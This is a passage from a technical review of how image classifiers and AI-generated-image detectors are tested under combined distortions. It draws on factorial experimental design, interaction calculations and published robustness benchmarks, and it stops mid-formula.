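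Losses also grow at very different rates as distortions get stronger. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of programs that count people in crowds, blur in the distant part of a scene worsened performance by 18% at the light setting and 182% at the high one. The effects of several other distortions changed much less between levels. An average over the levels therefore depends on which levels the tester chose.

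Some studies pool distortions by level instead of by type. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), for example, applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to small images and makes one test set per level, each containing all 15. If the corruptions vary in strength as much as in the table above, the level 3 set mixes nearly intact images with badly damaged ones.

A more modest approach is to compare the levels of each distortion only with each other. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests programs that search for people in aerial photographs, names a measurable image statistic for each corruption and requires its average to move steadily in one direction from level 1 to level 3. Eight of the nine corruptions passed directly on a fixed set of 20 images. The benchmark also scales blur widths to image size, because a ten-pixel blur damages a small image far more than a large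 one. These steps make the levels within one corruption meaningful, but they are not meant to show that level 2 blur is as severe as level 2 of any other corruption.

### Replacing levels with continuous visual change

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, drop the fixed levels altogether. They draw the strength of each distortion at random and then measure the resulting visual change with VIF (visual information fidelity), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. The change is

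$$v = \max(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF})$$

so 0 means an intact image and 1 means that no visual information is left. They calculate accuracy at each value of *v*, fit a smooth curve that can only fall, and take the area under it:

$$R = \int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$$

where *a(v)* is the accuracy at visual change *v*. The result is the average accuracy over the whole range from intact to unrecognisable.

The five levels of ImageNet-C leave large gaps by this measure. Shen and colleagues divided the range into narrow bands and counted a band as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 56% of the range for Gaussian blur, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur, while their own test sets covered 97%, 87% and 97%, respectively.

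The gaps can change how networks rank. ImageNet-C has almost no images with Gaussian noise below *v* = 0.5. In the study, the network SIN beat the network SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's noisy images but did worse over the full range.

A common visual scale also makes it possible to compare networks with people. Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on distorted images, covering 14 distortions. To compare a network with people, the researchers calculate

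$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h}$$

where $A_h$ is the area under the human curve and $A_{h>m}$ is the area by which the human curve lies above the network's. A value of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every strength. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.57 under glass blur.

None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise, though the three best beat people once *v* exceeded 0.85, where people could hardly recognise anything. The largest remaining gaps were under blur. These networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do.

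Distortions can also be grouped by how they affect people. Human accuracy fell in much the same way under four kinds of noise, and the same was true of five kinds of blur. Networks did not always follow this grouping. At high strengths, they coped better with uniform noise, in which every value within a range is equally likely, than with Gaussian noise, although people reacted to both alike. A classifier may therefore need separate tests for distortions that affect people similarly.

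VIF only suits distortions that don't change the picture's geometry, so flips, rotations and stretching still need another scale. The area under the curve is also an average that weights every degree of visual change equally, so images that have lost 90% of their visual information count as much as those that have lost 10%. That would poorly suit a platform where most uploads are only lightly compressed. Shen and colleagues note that testers can choose other weights, for instance to emphasise heavy snow for a network that will be used in the Arctic.

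## What the theory of experiments says about changing one factor at a time

Testing a classifier on one distortion at a time follows a design that statisticians call "one factor at a time". The experimenter changes one factor, here a distortion, and returns to the baseline before changing the next. Criticism of this design began with farming experiments, long before image classifiers existed.

Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, rejected a saying common among agricultural researchers in the 1920s, that a field trial should ask nature only one question at a time. Nature, he wrote, "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", because the answer to one question often depends on another.

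Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, quotes that passage and gives an example. One researcher tests fertilisers on the usual variety of a crop, while another compares varieties. After three years, the second researcher finds a better variety. The fertiliser results now apply to a variety that farmers will no longer grow, and they don't show whether the new one responds in the same way. The variety trials have the same weakness, because they used a different amount of fertiliser than farmers will now apply. Yates recommends a factorial design, which tests every variety with every level of fertiliser.

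He also reports a real trial on peas, with these total yields in pounds:

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it, so a researcher who put potash on every plot would have concluded that nitrogen hardly mattered. Yates acknowledges that the difference between the two responses was small enough to be due to chance, but any test that varies one factor at a time carries the same risk. If the "clean" images in a distortion test are already compressed, for example, the test measures the effect of blur on compressed images.

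Czitrom (1999) argues in *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* that factorial designs can also give more information for the same number of runs. Suppose there are seven factors, each either on or off. Changing one at a time takes eight runs, and each effect is estimated as the difference between two of them. A well-chosen set of eight combinations estimates each effect as the difference between the mean of four runs and the mean of the other four, which cuts the variance from random error to a quarter.

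This matters less for classifiers than for fields with uneven soil. An unchanged classifier normally gives the same score each time it runs on the same files, and a larger test set makes the score more precise. The averaged effect also measures something different, because it compares images that mostly have other distortions too. The objection that one distortion's effect may depend on another still applies fully to classifiers.

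### Interaction in a two-by-two table

These invented accuracy scores, in percent, cover two distortions and their combination:

| | No JPEG compression | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 95 | 92 |
| Blur | 90 | 70 |

Blur alone costs 5 points and compression alone costs 3. If the losses simply added up, the two together would cost 8 points and leave 87. The actual loss is 25 points, and the extra 17 are the interaction. For distortions *A* and *B*,

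$$I = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B) = M_A + M_B - M_{\text{clean}} - M_{AB}$$

where *D* is the drop from the clean score and *M* is the score itself. Here that gives 90 + 92 − 95 − 70 = 17. Yates divides the interaction by two, a common convention in statistics, which would make it 8.5.

A single-factor test supplies three of the four scores. Its results would be the same whether the missing score was 87 or 50, so two small separate drops don't guarantee a small joint drop. The joint drop could be large if a detector can recognise a fake from either of two traces, and blur erases one while compression erases the other. Either operation alone would leave a usable trace, but both together would leave none.

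The interaction can also be negative. Suppose both operations erase the same trace, so that blur lowers the score from 95 to 75, compression lowers it to 77, and both together lower it to 73. The separate losses add up to 38 points, but the joint loss is only 22, an interaction of −16. The second operation adds little to the loss because the first has already removed what the second would have damaged.

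A floor at chance level can produce the same pattern. Suppose blur lowers a detector's balanced accuracy from 95% to 65% and compression lowers it to 60%. The losses add up to 65 points, which would leave a score of 30%, but the score stops falling near 50%. The interaction is then about −20 even if the two operations erase unrelated traces. Repeating the test at milder levels helps distinguish the two explanations, because the expected score then stays above the floor.

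Another check is to change the rule for what counts as "no interaction". Yates stresses that statisticians impose the additive rule for convenience and that it isn't a property of the data. A reasonable alternative for balanced accuracy is to multiply the shares of the margin above 50% that survive each distortion:

$$M_{\text{expected}} = 50 + (M_{\text{clean}} - 50)\cdot\frac{M_A - 50}{M_{\text{clean}} - 50}\cdot\frac{M_B - 50}{M_{\text{clean}} - 50}$$

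If all the invented scores are balanced accuracies, this rule predicts 53% for the floor example, so a result near 50% is no longer surprising. For the shared trace it predicts 65%, still well below the actual 73%. For the table above it predicts 87%, almost the same as the additive rule, and the actual 70% is still far lower. An interaction that appears under both rules is better evidence that the distortions really affect each other.

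### Why order matters

The two-by-two table has only one cell for the combination, but two distortions can come in either order. Noise and blur show why this matters. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If *x* is the image, *e* is the noise and *B* is the blur, then, leaving aside pixels pushed beyond the darkest or brightest value,

$$B(x + e) = B(x) + B(e), \qquad \text{but noise after blur gives } B(x) + e$$

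The underlying picture is equally blurred whether noise is added before or after the blur, but the noise differs. Averaging *n* pixels with independent noise divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. A blur that averages each 3-by-3 square therefore reduces the standard deviation of earlier noise from 30 to 10, while noise added after the blur stays at 30. The blurred noise also changes more gradually from pixel to pixel, so a classifier may not react to it as it would to independent noise with a standard deviation of 10.

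Each order therefore needs its own score and has its own interaction. Suppose a classifier scores 95% on clean images, 90% after blur and 85% after noise, so the additive rule predicts 80% for both orders. If noise followed by blur gives 84% and blur followed by noise gives 70%, the interactions are −4 and 10. Averaging them would give 3 and hide most of the 10-point shortfall in the second order. Some pairs, such as mirroring an image and brightening it evenly, need only one test because they give the same pixels in either order.

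Practical knowledge can rule out other orders of distortions. Sensor noise enters a photograph before a platform compresses the upload, so noise after compression may not need testing. But the test is necessary if forgers might add noise to a downloaded file.

### How many combinations there are

ImageNet-C has 15 distortions at five severity levels each, which makes 75 single conditions. There are 15 × 14 × 5 × 5 = 5,250 ways to apply two different distortions in sequence, or half that if order is ignored. For three different distortions in sequence, there are 341,250. If each distortion can be absent or present at one of five levels, there are 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, combinations even in a fixed order.

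For a test set of 10,000 images and a classifier that processes 1,000 images per second, testing the 75 single conditions takes about 12 minutes. Testing all ordered pairs takes about 15 hours, and testing all chains of three takes 40 days. Testing every pair is feasible for a small image classifier, but it would take more than a year and a half for a video model that needs a second per clip.

### Testing a selection of combinations

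A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations of factors. With blur, noise and JPEG compression each on or off, there are eight combinations. The tester could run only four of them, such as clean images, blur with noise, blur with JPEG, and noise with JPEG. The tester then estimates the effect of blur by comparing results on the two image sets that have it with results on the two that don't.

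The drawback of this saving is that an interaction between noise and JPEG compression distorts the estimate for blur, because the two occur together only in a set without blur. Suppose blur really lowers the score by 5 points, and noise and JPEG together lower it by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The estimate for blur is then 5 − 10/2 = 0, so blur looks harmless, and no one could detect the mistake from the four scores.

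Larger fractions of the full design separate more effects. For ten factors, *Scientific Method*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, lists a full design of 1,024 runs and two fractions of 56 and 20 runs. The 56 runs are just enough to estimate a baseline, the ten factors' separate effects and all 45 pairwise interactions, assuming that no interactions involve three or more factors. The 20-run design estimates the separate effects without mixing in pairwise interactions, but it cannot tell all of those interactions apart. Changing one factor at a time would take 11 runs.

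Fractional factorial designs suit industrial processes better than images. In a typical balanced fraction, each distortion is applied in about half of the runs, so with ten distortions the average copy of the test set would have five at once. At ordinary strengths, many copies could be nearly unrecognisable and most scores close to chance. A tester would have to use mild distortions, and the results might not apply to stronger ones.

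A covering array, by contrast, is designed to find failures. It is a small set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two factors at least once. The four sets above also form a covering array, because for any two of the three distortions, one set has both, one has neither, and each of the other two has only one of them. With three distortions at six settings each, counting "absent" as a setting, 36 tests can cover all the pairs, compared with 216 for every combination. But many pairs appear only once and alongside the third distortion, so a tester can't tell from a low score what caused it.

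The tester can also draw chains at random and apply each one to a full copy of the test set. If the scores of different chains have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 chains give the average score with a standard error of 1.5 points. This is a good way to estimate average performance if chains are drawn in proportion to how often they occur in use, but a poor way to find one dangerous pair, since 100 random draws from 5,250 ordered pairs would miss any given pair 98% of the time.

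### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the software engineering conference ICSE, tests every distortion alone and every pair, then uses the results to predict how the classifier will perform on larger combinations. The predictions come from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It takes the severity levels of the distortions and estimates the probability that the classifier answers correctly.

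Three distortions at six settings each, including off, give 216 combinations, made up of one clean test, 15 single distortions, 75 pairs and 125 triples. The program measures the clean test, singles and pairs, 91 in all, and predicts the triples. Counting every order in which the distortions can be applied would raise the total to 916.

The experiments cover five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, finding objects in driving scenes, and judging whether two written questions mean the same thing. For each task, Arif and colleagues measured every combination to check the predictions. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true score. That figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, which are easy to predict. If all the larger errors were among the triples, up to about 17% of the triples could be off by more than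 10 points.

Averages over groups of combinations were more accurate, and Arif and colleagues put the overall error at under 7%. In the hardest group, the 27 triples with every distortion at level 3 or higher, the error in the average reached 10.9 points on one task. Predictions were less reliable for digits and traffic signs, where strong combinations had less regular effects.

Skipping the triples saved 58% of the computation. Stopping each test once its score had settled raised the saving to as much as 83%. With four distortions, the singles and pairs make up only 171 of the 1,296 combinations, and the average error was similar to that with three distortions. Training on singles and pairs worked better than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

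These results support measuring pairs of distortions, and they don't show that measuring single distortions is enough. A random forest trained only on single distortions would have no example of two acting together. Arif and colleagues warn that the method can fail when three distortions interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair, and they suggest measuring a few triples when this seems likely.

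The paper describes a shortcut that predicts accuracy under combined distortions from single-distortion results alone. If a classifier is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate distortions, and the distortions act independently, its expected accuracy under all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. The tester checks this rule on pairs of distortions before relying on it for larger combinations.

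The formula counts the mistakes the classifier makes on clean images more than once, though. The driving model is right 82.2% of the time on clean images, so for two harmless distortions the formula would predict an accuracy of 0.822², or 67.6%. Dividing each score by the clean score before multiplying removes this error. Even then, the formula can predict too large a loss if the same difficult images fail under each distortion. The random forest avoids both problems because it is trained on the measured pairs.

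Some combinations also make an image impossible to recognise, and a wrong answer on such an image is little evidence about the classifier. Arif and colleagues use a measure of image realism to filter out implausible combinations. In their small photographs, however, images with the same realism score could be recognisable or not, so someone still has to look at examples.

### How much of the space a test leaves out

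Researchers face the same problem in sensitivity analysis, the task of finding which inputs most affect a mathematical model's output. Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument against changing one input at a time in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues repeated the argument with numbers in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017).

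Take three inputs, each with a range of length 1, so that every combination is a point in a cube. The baseline is the centre. Moving one input to either end of its range reaches the middle of a face but never a corner. All the tested points therefore lie in the sphere that just fits inside the cube. With *k* inputs, the sphere's share of the volume is

$$V_k = \frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{k}{2}+1\right)}$$

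where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 52% for three inputs but only 0.25% for ten, so a one-at-a-time test of ten inputs leaves out at least 99.75% of the space. Even this is generous, because the tested points form a cross and don't fill the sphere.

A distortion test instead has its baseline, the clean images, at a corner of the cube, because every severity starts at zero and can only increase. The tested points lie along the edges that meet at that corner. The comparable region is the part of the cube within distance 1 of the corner. It fills exactly the same share of the cube's volume, because it is one of the $2^k$ equal pieces of a sphere with twice the radius.

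The untested combinations are farther away, however. With ten distortions, the corner where all are at full strength is 3 units from the nearest tested point, compared with 1.5 in the centred design. Distortions also only add damage to the baseline, so predicting a combination's score from the single tests means extrapolating from milder conditions.

Volume also exaggerates the problem because it counts every combination equally. Nearly all of the cube consists of images with ten distortions at once, which few uploads will have. How often distortions occur together would be a more useful measure. If each of ten distortions independently affects 10% of uploads, 35% of uploads have none, 39% have one and 26% have two or more. If each affects 30%, then 85% have two or more. If a platform shrinks and compresses every upload, they all have at least two.

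### When one factor at a time is enough

Changing one factor at a time requires few conditions, and the results are easy to interpret because, as Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge, if only one input has changed, it must have caused any change in the output. They accept the method for models known to be linear, meaning that the effects of the inputs add up. For a classifier, the corresponding condition is that interactions between distortions are small compared with the losses from each distortion alone, and only tests of combinations can establish that.

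Interactions don't matter if the question concerns one operation alone. A company that plans only to lower its JPEG quality from 90 to 70 can measure the effect directly. Its test images should have the same processing as its real uploads. Otherwise the result may not apply to those uploads, just as nitrogen's effect on plots with potash may not apply to plots without it.

Some engineering studies have found that changing one factor at a time can beat factorial methods. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* compares the approaches in simulations based on 27 published factorial experiments. But its one-at-a-time plans are adaptive, meaning the engineer keeps each change that improves the product and tests the next change from there. A distortion test goes back to the clean images every time, so these findings don't apply to it.

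A tester could adapt the idea to search for harmful chains of distortions. After finding the most damaging distortion, the tester keeps it, adds each of the others in turn, and keeps the worst addition. With 15 distortions at one level each, building a chain of three this way takes 15 + 14 + 13 = 42 conditions, while testing every ordered chain of three takes 2,730. The search can miss the worst chain if the distortions in it seem to do little damage on their own.

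Daniel (1973) considers one-at-a-time experiments economical when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but warns that interactions between pairs of factors can bias the results. He therefore proposes adding a few runs to the standard sequence, first to separate the individual effects from the interactions and then to estimate each interaction. In a distortion test, a large test set keeps random error small, and the added runs could sensibly start with the pairs of distortions that occur together most often in use, such as shrinking followed by compression.

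## Experiments that combine operations

Few robustness studies publish the score for a pair of distortions alongside the scores for each distortion alone. Lu, Upenik and Ebrahimi (2021) do this for four pairs in *Impact of Benign Modifications on Discriminative Performance of Deepfake Detectors*. They tested the deepfake detector Capsule-Forensics (called CapsuleNet in earlier sections), using the weights its developers released, on the first ten frames of each of 140 authentic and 560 fake videos from FaceForensics++.

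The detector's AUC on the unprocessed frames was 71.35%, far below the 99.20% it reached in the later study by Lu and Ebrahimi. The table gives the AUC in percent for each operation alone and for the pair. The "expected" column is a new calculation that assumes the pair's loss is the sum of the two separate losses.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Expected | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
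| Noise, then blur | 55.47 | 62.60 | 46.72 | 60.05 |
| Blur and gamma correction | 62.60 | 58.74 | 49.99 | 57.06 |
| Blur and JPEG 95 | 62.60 | 70.40 | 61.65 | 62.54 |
| Gamma correction and JPEG 95 | 58.74 | 70.40 | 57.79 | 60.30 |

All four pairs lowered the detector's score by less than the sum of the drops from each operation alone, partly because the detector started only 21 points above the 50% floor. The alternative rule from the previous section, which multiplies the shares of the margin above 50% that remain after each operation, predicts 53.2, 55.2, 62.0 and 58.4. The results for the last three pairs are within 2 points of these predictions, and with only 140 authentic videos, chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

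When blur follows noise, however, the score is almost 7 points higher than even the multiplying rule predicts, and 4.6 points higher than for noise alone. This is because blurring averages out some of the noise.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that blurring the noisy images made the result worse, based on accuracy, which fell from 56.61% to 54.33%. The two measures differ because blur improved the ranking of fakes over real images but left many scores on the wrong side of the threshold. Accuracy is also hard to interpret on this test set, since a program that called every frame fake would get 80%, about the same as the detector's 80.25% on unprocessed frames. Under stronger noise the detector's accuracy was 27.66%, not far above the 20% it would get by calling everything real, so noise evidently pushes its scores towards "real".

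In their 2022 framework, Lu and colleagues list combinations of two or three operations as a separate category, but the published table omits the scores for lack of space. They also apply chains of operations in training, where each image has a 50% chance of a change in brightness or contrast, then a 50% chance of blur, a 30% chance of noise and a 70% chance of JPEG compression. If these draws are independent, about 70% of the images receive at least two operations. Under noise of strength 30, XceptionNet scored 91.71% when trained this way and 49.64% when not. The published scores cover only one operation at a time, so they don't measure how well the detector handles the chains used in training.

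### Two distortions in both orders

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) made 69 test sets of 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One set is clean, and the other 68 have one or two distortions. The sets with two distortions combine salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) with either Gaussian noise or rotation, in both orders.

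One study trained AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG-19 on each of nine small training sets. One set was clean, four had a single distortion and four had a pair of distortions. The study then tested all 27 resulting classifiers on all 69 sets.

This design could show how much the order of two distortions matters. But the results table gives only summaries over the 69 sets, such as each classifier's mean, lowest and highest accuracy, so readers can't compare a pair of distortions with either one alone, or one order with the other.

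Dai and Berleant's main finding is that a classifier's accuracy varies least between test sets when it is trained on pairs of distortions. They measure this variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 2.94% after training on clean images, 1.82% after training on single distortions and 1.42% after training on pairs. Mean accuracy hardly differed, at 88.3%, 87.1% and 87.4%. They also report that training on pairs gave a much better worst case, with an average lowest accuracy of 89.57%. This appears to be a mistake, because the lowest accuracies in the table average 85.4%, and 89.57% is the average of the highest ones.

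The accuracies look odd. The ResNet50 trained on both kinds of noise scored between 81.72% and 82.18% on every test set, clean or distorted, and no classifier in the table scored below 81.6%. The software may have treated each image as ten yes-or-no predictions, one per class. A network that picks a class at random is right 10% of the time, and then all ten predictions are correct. Otherwise two are wrong, one for the class it picked and one for the true class. Its average score would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82%.

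If this explanation is right, some of the classifiers that seemed most stable were guessing on every set, and a one-point drop in the table could represent about five points of ordinary accuracy. The paper doesn't confirm the explanation, but Dai and Berleant have published their code and image sets, so other researchers could check it and calculate the missing scores for the pairs.

### Up to six corruptions at once

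Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, studied combinations of more than two corruptions. They used six corruptions at one fixed strength each: reduced contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, rotation by 90 degrees, and a swirl that twists the image. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one of the six, then tested them on combinations that were not in the training data.

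The test has 160 combinations: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 chains of three, and 30 chains each of four, five and six. Six different corruptions can be applied in 720 orders, so Mason and colleagues had to sample the longer chains. They ran the test on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and photographs of 388 people's faces.

The networks were nearly as accurate on each single corruption as a network trained and tested on clean images. On combinations, accuracy fell as the number of corruptions rose. It was far above chance for pairs and still fairly good for chains of three, but rarely above chance for chains of five or six. People may also be unable to recognise some of the images with five or six corruptions, so the results for long chains are weaker evidence against the networks than those for pairs.

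The pairs are informative because each corruption alone reduced accuracy so little. The additive rule therefore predicts almost no loss for two together, and nearly all of the actual loss is interaction. No pair reached the accuracy of clean images under ordinary training, not even pairs that destroy no information, such as inverting the colours and then rotating the image. The networks had learned to handle each change separately but couldn't fully combine what they had learned.

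In the usual single-factor test, the classifier has not trained on the distortions. The experiments by Mason and colleagues are closer to the case of a developer who finds that a classifier is weak to blur and to noise, adds blurred images and noisy images to the training set, and then no longer sees either weakness in single-factor tests. The results suggest that the developer should still test images that are both blurred and noisy.

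They also tried two other ways of training. Contrastive training rewards a network for representing an image the same way whichever corruption it has. It improved accuracy on combinations only slightly. The other method adds a module to the network for each corruption, trained to undo that corruption's effect on the network's internal representation. For an image with blur and inverted colours, the tester switches on both modules. This method worked best in almost every comparison, but it requires the tester to know which corruptions each image has, and its accuracy varied a lot between training runs.

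Mason and colleagues then measured how similarly the networks' internal units responded to the different single corruptions. On the handwritten characters, this similarity had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations. Results on the other datasets were mostly the same, although ordinary training on CIFAR-10 showed a positive correlation. A network whose responses barely change under each corruption alone may therefore still fail when several corruptions occur together.

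The paper presents one of three training runs for each dataset, chosen as the most instructive. The exact gaps between methods are therefore less reliable than the steady fall in accuracy from two corruptions to six.

### Random chains of one to five operations

RealDeg-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *GlobalForge*, applies chains of operations to detectors of AI-generated images. It has seven operations:

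| Operation | Strengths |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 90, 80, 70, 60, 40 |
| Gaussian blur | Width 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Resizing | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 of the original size |
| Gaussian noise | Variance 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Brightness | −0.2, −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 |
| Contrast | −0.3, −0.2, +0.1, +0.2 |
| Saturation | 0.6, 0.8, 1.3, 1.5 times the original |

All 13 conditions use the same 3,375 real and 3,978 generated images. In the seven single-operation conditions, the strength varies randomly from image to image, so each score averages over mild and severe versions of the operation. Five more conditions apply chains of one, two, three, four or five operations. For each step on each image, the software picks one of the seven operations at random and then one of its strengths.

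An operation can occur more than once in a chain, as when several platforms compress the same picture in turn. Repetition is very common in the long chains, with 85% of five-step chains repeating at least one operation.

The paper tests 12 existing detectors and two versions of its own, GlobalForge-d2 and GlobalForge-d3, which use different pretrained image networks. These are the balanced accuracies in percent for the six detectors that scored above 70% on clean images:

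| Detector | Clean | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalForge-d3 | 87.77 | 86.87 | 85.18 | 82.81 | 81.27 | 79.53 |
| B-Free | 84.44 | 81.80 | 78.60 | 76.59 | 74.49 | 72.94 |
| GAPL | 86.31 | 83.89 | 79.87 | 76.14 | 72.38 | 71.27 |
| GlobalForge-d2 | 89.31 | 83.54 | 79.34 | 74.58 | 72.14 | 69.24 |
| DDA | 84.77 | 81.40 | 78.07 | 74.52 | 71.16 | 68.59 |
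| DRCT | 74.79 | 71.96 | 69.44 | 66.32 | 64.08 | 62.28 |

The existing detectors' scores decline fairly evenly with each added operation, although the paper describes "cliff-like drops". DDA, for example, loses between 2.6 and 3.6 points at every step.

The ranking changes considerably as the chains get longer. GlobalForge-d2 is the most accurate on clean images but fourth after five steps, while B-Free moves from fifth to second. GAPL scores higher than GlobalForge-d2 on chains of every length, yet GlobalForge-d2 has the better published average (82.79 against 82.13). That average gives the clean condition as much weight as all five chain conditions together, so GlobalForge-d2's 3-point lead on clean images outweighs its losses on chains.

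The two GlobalForge detectors were partly prepared for this test because they were trained on copies of images with random JPEG compression, blur and colour changes, though not noise or resizing.

### Do the single losses add up?

RealDeg-Bench allows a direct check of whether losses from single operations predict the losses from chains. Since each step draws one of the seven operations with equal probability, the expected loss per step is the average of the seven single-operation losses, $\bar{D}$. If losses add up, the expected score after *N* steps is

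$$M_N = M_{\text{clean}} - N\bar{D}$$

GAPL, for example, averages 83.38% over the seven operations, 2.93 points below its clean score of 86.31%. If each step lowered the score by that average amount, five steps would lower it by 14.7 points, to 71.6%. The observed score is 71.3%.

The multiplying rule needs only a small change. Let *r* be the share of the margin above 50% that survives an average single operation. Then

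$$M_N = 50 + (M_{\text{clean}} - 50)\,r^N$$

For GAPL, *r* is 33.38 / 36.31, or 0.919, and the expected score after five steps is 73.8%. The paper contains neither prediction. The figures in this table are new calculations from its published scores:

| Detector | Mean of seven single operations | Five steps, adding | Five steps, multiplying | Five steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalForge-d3 | 86.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
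| B-Free | 81.4 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| GAPL | 83.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| GlobalForge-d2 | 83.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| DDA | 81.4 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| DRCT | 71.9 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 62.3 |

Addition predicts the scores of GAPL and DDA with errors below one point. Its predictions are 2 to 4 points off for GlobalForge-d3, B-Free and DRCT, and 10 points too low for GlobalForge-d2. Multiplication is never more than 2.6 points off. For two steps, addition is within 0.6 points for every detector except GlobalForge-d2, where its prediction is 2.1 points too low.

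GlobalForge-d2 probably departs from the additive rule because nearly all its losses come from two operations. Blur alone lowers its score by 19.4 points and noise by 18.9, while the other five together lower it by less than 4. About 81% of five-step chains contain blur or noise at least once, and many contain two or more such steps. The additive rule subtracts about 19 points for each one. If only the first blur or noise step counted, the expected score would be about 71.0%, much closer to the observed 69.2%. Once one of these operations has removed the traces that the detector relies on, repeating it or adding the other seems to do little further harm.

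GlobalForge-d3, by contrast, loses more than its small losses on single operations predict. It should lose 6.2 points over five average steps, but it loses 8.2. The single-operation tests therefore slightly overstate how well this detector, the most robust in the table, handles long chains.

### How much the agreement means

The additive prediction for GAPL is close to the observed score partly by luck. The one-step condition applies one random operation to each image, so its score should equal the mean of the seven single-operation scores. The two differ by 0.03 to 0.51 points across the six detectors, which roughly indicates the chance variation in the test. A five-step prediction multiplies any error in the average loss by five. If GAPL's prediction is calculated from its one-step score instead of the seven separate scores, it rises from 71.6% to 74.2%, almost 3 points above the observed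 score.

Seven of the other eight detectors in the test, including NPR, UnivFD and SAFE, can't contribute to the check because they are near chance on clean images and their scores can barely fall. The eighth, AIDE, scores 63.8% on clean images and loses an average of 5.1 points per operation. Subtracting five such losses gives 38.3%, which is meaningless because it is well below chance. The multiplying rule gives 51.4%, and the observed score is 55.3%.

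The JPEG results are also strange. Thirteen of the 14 detectors scored within 0.13 points of their clean baseline after compression at qualities from 90 down to 40. In the CuRe paper's test on other images, compression at quality 70 lowered GAPL's score by 5.5 points and DDA's by 7.8. The images in RealDeg-Bench may be unusually resistant to compression, or the compression step may not have worked as described. If compression left the images almost unchanged, a seventh of the steps in the chains did almost nothing. The comparison between predicted and observed scores would still be valid, but the chains would provide little evidence about the effects of compression, the operation that platforms apply most often.

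The average loss per operation also depends heavily on the images. In one test, *GlobalForge* applies one random RealDeg-Bench operation to images from six older collections. GAPL's average score fell from 95.8% to 87.0%, a loss three times as large as on RealDeg-Bench. These figures need some caution, because SAFE's score in the same table rises from 49.6% to 68.2% when the images are degraded. Still, a tester who wants to predict the effect of chains of operations on one collection should measure the loss from each operation alone on that collection.

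The most important limit is that each score averages over many different chains. With seven operations there are 49 ordered pairs, counting repeats, and 16,807 chains of five. Opposite interactions in the two orders of a pair can cancel, and averaging can hide a single bad pair. If combining blur and resizing lowers performance by 20 points more than expected in either order, the two-step score falls by only 20 × 2 / 49, or 0.8 points.

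The results therefore support using the average single-operation loss as a rough forecast of the average score on random chains of the same operations, but only for detectors with small or evenly spread losses. The average doesn't show that any particular chain is harmless. Platforms don't process images in random order, so anyone evaluating a detector for a platform that always shrinks images and then compresses them needs its score on that sequence.

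RealDeg-Bench could provide more detail, because its developers store the operations and strengths applied to each image. The two-step condition has about 150 images for each ordered pair of operations. At a balanced accuracy of 80%, the standard error is roughly 3 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 10 points or more in a pair, but not one of 3 points. Pooling the two orders of each pair would double the number of images but hide any effect of order.

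### Following each item through the test

Average accuracy can also hide a change in which images a classifier gets wrong, because its accuracy under a combination may still match what the single-factor results predict. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) presents a method for finding such changes. Sawada and Kasahara tested robot-control programs, not image classifiers, but the method suits any test that scores the same items under several conditions.

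The programs receive camera images and a written instruction, such as an order to put a bottle in a basket, and control a simulated robot arm. Sawada and Kasahara changed the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting position, the quality of the camera images, the accuracy of the arm's movements, and the wording of the instruction. They used 40 tasks with 10 starting situations each, or 400 cases at each of three severity levels. Each program attempted every case seven times, once under each of the six changes alone and once under all six together, with the same settings as in the separate runs.

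Matching the runs this way exposes two kinds of case that an average can't show:

- An *emergent failure* is a case in which the program succeeds under every change alone but fails when they occur together.
- A *compensated success* is a case in which the program fails under at least one change alone but succeeds when they occur together.

If $R_e$ and $R_c$ are the shares of cases of each kind, then

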